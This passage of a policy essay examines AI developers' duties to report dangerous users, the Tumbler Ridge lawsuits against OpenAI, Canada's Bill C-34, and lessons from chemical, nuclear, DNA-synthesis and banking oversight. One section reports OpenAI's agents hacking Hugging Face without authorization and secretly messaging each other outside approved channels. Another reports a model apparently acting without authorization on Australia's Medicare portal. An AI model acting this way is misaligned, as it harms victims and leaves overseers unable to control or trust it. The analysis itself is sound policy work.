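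By November OpenAI was asking the judge to dismiss 41 suits, and Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI replies that it had no duty to do so and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects chatbot conversations. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. According to OpenAI, none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and starting in November 2025 Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. The province counts more than 29,000 messages in the full history, so the two counts may cover different messages.

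One plaintiff relies on a duty that California imposes on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient killed a student after telling his therapist of his plan, the state's supreme court held that a therapist may have to take steps to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A therapist has clinical training and usually knows the patient's name and history. OpenAI has neither, but it has a written record of everything the user typed and a team it set up to look for danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has made a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

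Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge attack, no court has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. In economic theory, liability should work fairly well in a case like this, because OpenAI can afford to compensate the victims, the victims know whom to sue, and the logs exist. But the parties are still arguing over which country should hear the case. OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia, while the province wants the case to stay in the United States, where it says the chat logs and internal review records are (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is to hear that question on 17 December.

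The parties have also disputed who may see the evidence. OpenAI wanted the conversations sealed, citing the RCMP's investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She found that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. The parties must file the complaints publicly on 8 December, leaving out instructions for making weapons.

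British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had less success. In February, the office asked OpenAI about its policies and its applications' exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. By October, OpenAI had asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company is entitled to challenge an order it thinks unlawful, and the RCMP says that every company to which it sent a request has complied. But the commissioner, an independent regulator, has not learned much through voluntary cooperation.

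### Would a duty to report have prevented the attack?

Some of OpenAI's critics believe that a report to the police in June 2025 would have saved eight lives. A legal duty to report would have done so only if it covered what the reviewers saw and OpenAI applied it correctly. The police would also have had to find Van Rootselaar, take the report seriously, and respond in a way that still made a difference eight months later.

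The police could probably have found her. OpenAI linked the account to her within days of the attack, but by then it had a name to search for, while the police would have had to start from the account.

Once police found her, they could have spoken to her and her family and asked about guns. Canada's Criminal Code lets police apply for a warrant to seize weapons from someone when safety requires it. British Columbia's mental health law lets them take a person to a doctor if the person seems to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger someone. But describing violence to a chatbot is not usually a crime, so they probably could not have detained her for long. If the report about the mall is right, a tip would also have given the wrong location, but taking away any guns she had would have protected the school as well as the mall.

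Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose a clear duty made a report 90% likely, and the police then had an 80% chance of identifying and visiting her. Suppose the visit had a 25% chance of preventing the attack in February, for example by leading to treatment or the loss of access to weapons. The duty would then have had an 18% chance of preventing the attack. Nobody knows the real figures, and the chance that a visit would have prevented the attack is the hardest to guess.

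An 18% chance of saving eight people would easily justify one report. But OpenAI would have had to report everyone whose messages looked equally alarming, and most of those people would have been harmless, because so few users are planning an attack. The evidence shows only that a duty to report might have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI could also have done more, without involving the police, to detect banned users who return. Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT after her ban, and better detection might have kept her off it or brought her back to the reviewers' attention. A rule requiring developers to enforce their own bans would raise fewer privacy problems than a duty to report, though it would still mean checking who new users are.

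### What threshold the duty would need

An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The employees allegedly thought the threat was credible, but that would meet only half of OpenAI's standard. OpenAI may therefore have applied the standard correctly and still made a bad decision, which suggests that the standard was part of the problem.

| Possible threshold for telling the police | Would it have covered the messages of June 2025? |
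|---|---|
| An imminent and credible risk of serious harm, as in OpenAI's standard | Probably not |
| A serious threat against an identifiable victim, as in California's rule for therapists | Unclear, since the reported target was a mall |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Probably, since staff considered calling the police |
| Any conversation about committing violence | Yes, along with the conversations of many novelists |

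Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, told Global News that "imminent" is an important threshold because a lower one would produce false positives and stigmatize people. She added that too high a threshold would miss real threats, which "may have been the case" here. OpenAI warns that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

The obvious compromise is a threshold that requires a credible threat but not an imminent one. This would cover a person who has a target and a method but no date. Only the developers have the facts needed to determine how many extra reports it would produce. OpenAI could apply the lower threshold to its past cases and publish the count, which legislators should want before writing a duty into law.

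### Geist's objection

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a duty to report. In a February op-ed in the *Globe and Mail*, he distinguished rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make a company watch what people tell the chatbot. He thinks rules requiring companies to watch would encourage them to monitor their users more closely and could bring the police to innocent people's doors. He also doubts that such a rule could be limited to chatbots. Texts, e-mails and documents stored online pass through technology companies too, so the same reasoning would apply to almost everything people write. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to actively monitor and report on e-mails.

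Geist does not think OpenAI behaved especially badly. It found a possible risk and staff discussed it. From what he has heard, he considers the company's high standard for reporting "quite reasonable". He objects that a minister had to summon executives to learn what the standard was. He would require companies to publish their criteria for going to the police and to report each year how many disclosures they made. If the published standards proved too strict, government could help develop uniform ones.

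The comparison with e-mail is weak because an e-mail provider only carries messages between people, while a chatbot writes answers that may contribute to the harm. OpenAI also already scans conversations for violence and has staff read some of them, so a law that required it only to pass on serious threats its reviewers had already found would not require more scanning. Geist's concern about incentives still applies, though, because a company that faced fines for missing a threat would probably scan more and report anything doubtful.

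Other critics doubt that the police could use the reports. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that people type a vast amount that could suggest some kind of harm, and that officers lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. He also warned that laws written after a horrific crime may not prevent similar crimes. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questions how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

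Opponents say that transparency alone leaves the decision with the company. Solomon said after the February meeting that internal review "is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry researcher at McGill University, wants external oversight because he thinks AI developers should not judge their own safety.

Publishing the criteria would have let officials and the public argue about the word "imminent" before anyone died, though it would not by itself have changed the decision of June 2025. People might not have objected to the standard, since it sounds sensible to someone who doesn't know what happened afterward.

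### What the law permits and requires

Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to call the police but did not require it to. According to Global News, a company "may" disclose personal information to the authorities if it believes that there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law. Each company therefore sets its own threshold for disclosure. It is uncertain whether another part of current law created a duty to report in this case, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

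American law also mostly allows companies to report threats without requiring them to. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services may hand over the contents of messages, but it lets them tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A company that believed the Act covered its chatbot would have a reason to report only urgent threats. But Corley found in her December order that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

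A law that ordered American companies to search conversations would face a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and police need a warrant for most searches of private papers. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but if a statute requires the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways ran under federal rules. It upheld the tests as reasonable, so a compulsory search is not automatically unlawful. Still, if a judge ruled a search unconstitutional, prosecutors could lose the evidence it produced against a real plotter. Courts have not settled how much privacy people can expect in conversations with a chatbot.

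Congress avoided this problem in its law on child abuse material. An online service that learns of apparent child abuse material on its systems must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law explicitly does not require services to monitor their users or search for the material.

This arrangement produced over 20 million reports in 2024, but it also lets companies decide how hard to look. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports and Apple made 267. The difference is partly due to what the companies' products do and partly to how hard each company looks. A duty to report violent threats would create the same choice. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, described the temptation not to look when he commented on cuts to safety teams: "If you don't know, then you can't be held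 responsible," he told Global News.

Threats are also harder to identify than abuse images. Software can match many illegal images to known copies, and possessing one is a crime whatever the owner intends, but a duty to report threats depends on someone judging intent. The center is still a useful model for where reports might go, because a specialist body could screen out weak ones before they reached local police.

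European Union law also separates searching from reporting. Under the Digital Services Act, governments may not impose a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. But a hosting service must promptly inform the police if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty also covers crimes that are likely to happen, even if the threat is not imminent. If a similar rule had covered OpenAI in Canada, the company would have found its silence much harder to justify. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, since its operator stores the user's messages but also generates the replies.

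### Canada's bill

Canada has not made reporting compulsory so far. The government's main proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. In February the minister responsible, Marc Miller, said the government would not tie its planned legislation to Tumbler Ridge. By late November he was citing the attack to defend the bill before a parliamentary committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

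The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would affect a case like Van Rootselaar's in two ways. Under section 51, if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Under section 58, the operator must disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about users who may kill or seriously harm others. It must also tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

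Because of the words "if any", a company could comply by disclosing that it has no criteria. The chatbot sections do not require it to notify the police about anyone. This approach is close to Geist's proposal for transparency first, and his worry about surveillance applies less to it than to a reporting duty. Section 51 still requires some monitoring, because software has to recognize the intention before it can interrupt, but a false alarm there only gives the user an unwanted referral to a helpline.

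A stronger duty could come later without a new statute. Section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to harm someone, and these might include notifying the police. The commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, a post on GALA's legal blog. Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

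Critics already think the chatbot provisions go too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that the bill does not define a suitable crisis service and warns that the term could include the RCMP. That reading seems strained, since the chatbot only has to direct the user to the service. But a company that wanted to please the regulator might do more than the text requires.

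The committee was due to finish hearing witnesses in December and consider amendments in the new year. The bill must then pass its remaining stages in both houses. In September, British Columbia's then attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that people and companies could more clearly be held accountable for what an AI does. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the same month that Parliament would address AI safety, but left it unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

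The privacy dispute may next extend to data retention and access. Another Canadian bill would make electronic services keep more data about their customers' communications and make it easier for police and intelligence officers to obtain that data, sometimes without a warrant. More than 20 civil society groups have objected, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a digital rights group, says no democracy should force basic services to keep a "filing cabinet" on people suspected of no crime. A developer that had to spot plotters across months of conversation would need to keep similar records on its users.

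### A spying campaign that the developer found

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points. The attackers had posed as a security firm doing authorized tests and had split the operation into tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

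The company noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts, informed affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its account about two months after it first detected the activity. California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so this is good evidence that a developer can monitor its users, find serious misuse and disclose it without a law on frontier AI.

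But telling people was much easier for Anthropic than it was for OpenAI in June 2025. The attack was already happening, so Anthropic did not have to predict what a troubled person might do. The victims were organizations that could strengthen their defences. Publicizing the attack also showed customers that Anthropic's monitoring worked, whereas a report to the RCMP about a young woman in Tumbler Ridge would have brought OpenAI no credit.

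Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to check the claims or look for the same attackers elsewhere. A reporting duty that set a standard for technical detail could make disclosures more useful, even from developers that would report voluntarily.

### An attack that the victim disclosed first

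Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills. The agents acted without authorization, and no malicious customer was behind the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

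The developer therefore had nothing to report until four days after the victim had disclosed the incident publicly. A law that sets a deadline from discovery would not have produced an earlier warning. User monitoring would not have helped either, because there was no user to monitor. In its own investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Only a rule requiring OpenAI to monitor its own systems closely enough to notice the problem would have made an incident report useful.

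California is now trying to enforce such a standard after the fact. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major laboratory has found. Both statements may be true, and if the problem is that common, a rule for the whole industry makes more sense than a lawsuit against one company.

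### Late notice to a government

OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In this incident, too, a model seems to have acted without authorization. The delay is harder to excuse than the one after the Hugging Face attack, because a developer that knows about an incident can choose when to disclose it.

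Companies sometimes have good reasons to wait before making an incident public. They need to establish the facts, and an early announcement can show other attackers where a weakness is. Neither reason justifies waiting to tell the affected organization, because it may have records that would help establish the facts and is usually the only one that can repair its system. A sensible rule would set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for telling the public.

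The Australian case also raises the question of whom a developer must inform. A law that requires developers to report to an American state's authorities does not guarantee that a foreign government will hear about a problem with its own website. Developers could fill that gap more easily than a patchwork of national laws could, if they promised to notify any affected party within a fixed time and kept that promise.

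### The cases that nobody hears about

These four cases became known because someone died, a victim spoke up or a developer disclosed what it had found, so they are a poor sample of what happens. If a developer reports a user, the police visit and no attack follows, the public will probably never learn of it. If someone uses a model to prepare an attack and nobody notices, that case is missing too. The sample could therefore make self-regulation look worse than it is, because failures are well publicized, or better, because some misuse goes undetected.

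Even complete records would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer referred 200 people to the police in a year and none of them attacked anyone. The police might have prevented several attacks, or all 200 people might have been harmless. Researchers could learn more by comparing people just above the reporting threshold with people just below it, whose messages would have been almost equally alarming. Attacks are so rare that such a study would probably find none in either group, but researchers could still count how often officers found a weapon or a written plan, and how often they needlessly frightened a family.

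McQuinn has asked for basic data on whom the companies have banned for threatening to harm themselves or others, and whether anyone followed up. Bill C-34 would supply only part of this. A developer would have to count the users it reported to the police but, unless regulations required it, not those its reviewers considered reporting and did not. If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar would not have appeared in those figures.

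## What voluntary and compulsory rules did in other industries

AI developers have made public safety promises for little more than three years, and much of what they do remains secret, so older industries offer a longer record to study. Chemical companies wrote their own code of conduct, and nuclear operators arranged their own inspections. Most sellers of synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders, while the law requires American banks to report suspicious customers.

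### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

Each company set its own targets, as a developer does in its safety framework, and graded its own progress. The code required continuing reductions in waste, which a company could achieve by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper. Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other, and in the code's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) quotes a board member who called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

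King and Lenox studied the code's effect at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the code would have looked like a success without a comparison group.

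Firms chose whether to join, which makes the result harder to interpret. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms whose plants were dirtier than similar plants elsewhere. King and Lenox suspect that some wanted the reputation of membership without the effort. But members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or differed from non-members in ways that nobody recorded. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, one of their tests no longer showed a clear disadvantage for members. That test was weak because few firms had joined or left after the start.

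Later researchers looked for factors that affected whether a firm joined but should not otherwise have affected its results. The code looked worse on pollution when they used this method. Members' plants emitted an estimated 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership did reduce accidents, by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%. This estimate relies on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators pushed firms to join but did not itself make plants safer. That assumption is open to doubt, because a manager worried about pollution inspectors may also repair a faulty valve. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, which still amounts to $180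 million a year in avoided losses.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Misuse of an AI model, like pollution, harms people outside the company, but an attack that killed many people would get at least as much publicity as an explosion. The chemical evidence therefore suggests that voluntary codes do better at preventing harms that also hurt the company, not that they always fail.

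The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm hurt other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after Responsible Care was created. Investors may have been right to worry less if the code prevented accidents, but a code that reassures outsiders without changing much weakens the pressure for a law. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusts, and AI in 2026 fits that description fairly well.

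### Adding an auditor

The chemical industry later tightened its Responsible Care program. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a modernized management system and a compulsory security program with outside verification. From 2005, members had to get certificates from independent auditors. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. He adds that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

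*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members across 1,136 facilities before and after the change, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* likewise reports no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit. But an auditor can certify that a company has a management system without checking whether its plants pollute less, and the two studies together give reason to doubt that the auditors in the White House accord will achieve much.

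These studies were possible only because American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions each year. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, as researchers found when they scored developers on their White House promises. Compulsory disclosure is therefore useful even to people who prefer self-regulation, because it lets outsiders check whether self-regulation works.

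### Nuclear power: inspectors from other plants

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the operators of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, inspect and grade each plant. The operators' chief executives then hear the grades in a closed meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

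*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the standard account of why this worked. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said each operator was a hostage of every other, since an accident anywhere could close plants everywhere. Around 1980, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced about 63% of the power it could have. By 2014, a typical reactor had no automatic shutdowns in a year and produced more than 90%.

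Those figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Rees drew on well over 100 interviews, which are a good way to learn how the pressure worked but can't show what would have happened without it.

INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticized management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and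 the utility's top executives were gone within about a year.

The commission's critics doubt that it was a strong regulator. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a campaign group's report, accuses it of favoring the industry and leaving some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years. If that is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the improvement. Inspectors from both bodies also missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

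The blogger Jack Devanney credits insurance instead. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear liability law, all operators contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The incentive he describes is real, though his contempt for the commission makes him a poor judge of its role.

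A similar pool would make liability work somewhat better for AI. In the invented example from the economic theory, a developer worth $100 billion refused a $300 million safeguard that would have halved a 0.1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss. If five such developers had to pay for each other's catastrophes, one developer's safeguard would save the group an average of $250 million a year, or $50 million each. The group's saving would still be slightly less than the safeguard's cost, and the developer that bought it would save no more than it would alone. But the other four would together save $200 million a year, so they would want to inspect the safeguard, as the nuclear operators inspected each other's plants.

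Inspection by rivals would be harder in AI. Rees attributes part of INPO's success to the small number of companies and to regulation that reduced competition between them. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's safeguards would learn things of commercial value to OpenAI. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies set up a safety institute modeled on INPO, but acknowledged that they guard their technology from each other more than nuclear utilities do. It also called for a stronger government regulator alongside the institute.

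### When self-policing is more than symbolic

The nuclear case is a single industry with no comparison group. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides better evidence on the regulator's role. Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves, to find out which ones kept that promise.

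Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because a company in that position mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

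According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers similarly found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterward, and that regulators inspected them less. Releases fell only at facilities with clean records, and regulators, sensibly, seem to have reduced inspections only at those facilities.

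This supports giving more freedom to a developer with a good record, if someone can find out what that record is. It gives less support to a voluntary scheme that treats all signatories alike. Polluting plants have been inspected for years, but a frontier developer's record consists largely of what it has chosen to publish and what its victims have discovered.

### DNA synthesis: when one careless seller is enough

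Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to sell the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Most American and European suppliers voluntarily screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which the industry founded in 2009, follow a common protocol and say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity.

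A code that covered 80% of chemical production could have prevented most of the pollution. But self-regulation is weakest in DNA synthesis, even if nearly every supplier takes part, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen or screens badly. The same is true of AI models if an attacker can choose freely among them.

Test purchases suggest that participation isn't the only problem. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to his home. Voluntary screening was well established by the time Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested the industry for *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024). They ordered parts of the 1918 influenza virus's genetic sequence, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. That virus killed tens of millions of people.

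The suppliers have a partial defense. Selling the parts was legal, and the buyers were real scientists at a real institution, so a customer check might properly have cleared them. The test therefore doesn't show that a stranger would have succeeded 36 times. But a supplier can only judge whether a buyer should have the parts if it notices what is being ordered, and the result gives little reason to think most suppliers did.

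Voluntary cooperation has also worked quickly. A team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognized them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how the team warned the software's makers, who improved it before the team published. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A regulator would have struggled to adopt a new rule that fast, though a rule could have required every supplier to install the improvement.

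Screening costs money and delays orders, which gives careless suppliers an advantage. Nonprofit groups now offer free screening software, but suppliers still have to pay people to examine flagged orders. Some of the larger suppliers have supported a legal requirement because it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

Governments have moved slowly towards compulsion. The United States first tried to use its spending power. Under a framework published in 2024, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. His AI Action Plan that July again called for a screening requirement backed by enforcement. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar,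 a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders, whoever their customers are.

Britain issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check that customers have a legitimate need. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

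The American episode shows a weakness of compulsory rules that their supporters tend to overlook. The president can withdraw a requirement that rests on an executive order or a grant condition. Meanwhile, the consortium's members could keep screening under their own protocol.

### Banks: compulsory user monitoring

American banks have monitored their customers for the government for decades. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It usually has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, and it may not tell the customer. The law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports and punishes them for failing to file. This is the closest existing equivalent to a law that would make AI developers watch for dangerous users and report them to the authorities.

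Banks and other financial firms filed 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects them. The best cost figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. Nineteen banks told the institute that in 2017 they spent $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts, which led to 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports drew any follow-up from law enforcement.

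If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led an investigator to contact the bank. The total cost comes to $3,750 per report, although some of the money paid for other duties, such as checking customers' identities. The lobby group wants lighter rules and chose which numbers to publish. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance took up 0.4% to 2.4% of their operating expenses, generally a larger share at the smaller banks.

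The reports can be useful even when follow-up is rare, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The same audit surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports in their work. It could not establish how many crimes the reports helped to solve, let alone prevent, and after half a century of compulsory reporting nobody has a good estimate of how much crime it stops.

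Compulsory bank reporting did nothing to prevent the September 11 attacks. Staff of the 9/11 Commission found that no bank had filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 hijackers beforehand, and concluded that no bank should have, because the transactions looked ordinary. Plotters who ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen may be easier to detect than men who open a checking account, but the case is still a serious warning about the limits of compulsory monitoring against a small, careful group.

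Heavier fines could make the reports less useful. In *A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that knows more than the government about which transactions are suspicious. If the fine for missing a criminal is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and the government learns little from any single report. Geist fears the same response from AI companies. Takáts suggests smaller fines and a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing weak reports.

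Fines can also be too small or come too late. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Over six years it had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions, about 92% of its total, while criminals laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through its branches. The bank was legally required to monitor transactions and was under regular federal supervision the whole time, so a compulsory rule does not guarantee that a company will comply.

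Bank reporting is an imperfect guide to AI for three reasons. Banks know who their customers are, while many chatbot users give little more than an e-mail address. Money laundering involves repeated transactions with amounts and dates that software can compare, whereas a reviewer reading a chat has to guess at the user's intent. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional privacy interest in the bank's records of their accounts, but courts may well treat a long private conversation differently.

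### What a law could supply

Each of these schemes worked or failed for more than one reason. The table lists the features that seem to matter most, with the White House accord for comparison.

| Scheme | Who can punish a company that falls short? | Do failures at one company hurt the others? | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Toxic emissions and accidents |
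| Nuclear inspectorate | The NRC, which can close a plant | Yes, and they share the cost | Shutdowns, output and safety violations |
| DNA screening | Nobody, where it is voluntary | Probably a little | Results of test purchases |
| Bank reporting | Regulators and prosecutors | Not much | Number of reports, but not crimes prevented |
| White House accord | Nobody | Yes, after the Hugging Face attack | Whether auditors and committees exist |

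Companies in both the chemical and nuclear industries shared a reputation with their rivals, so shared reputation alone cannot explain why the nuclear scheme did better. It gets companies to sign a code, but each would still prefer that its rivals do the expensive part. In nuclear power, the regulator gave companies a reason to do that part too. Banks face strong penalties, but regulators can check whether they file reports more easily than they can check other conduct, so banks file a great many reports.

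A government can create penalties and a regulator by statute, but not a good measure of safety. Test purchases suggest one possible measure. An official tester could send an AI developer disguised requests for dangerous help, as researchers did with DNA suppliers, and count how many got past its safeguards. Developers would find this test harder to satisfy with paperwork than chemical companies found certification. The test would need regular updating and testers at least as inventive as the attackers.

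## Laws in force and bills before the US Congress

No American law in force provides for outside testers to check an AI developer's safeguards with disguised requests. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027. European Union requirements go further. Congress has passed no law on the subject, but in June 2026 the federal government used export law to halt access to two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks.

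### The enacted laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share long passages word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The EU AI Act covers the same companies when they offer their models in Europe. It focuses on "systemic risk", a broader and vaguer idea that includes large-scale harm to public health and safety.

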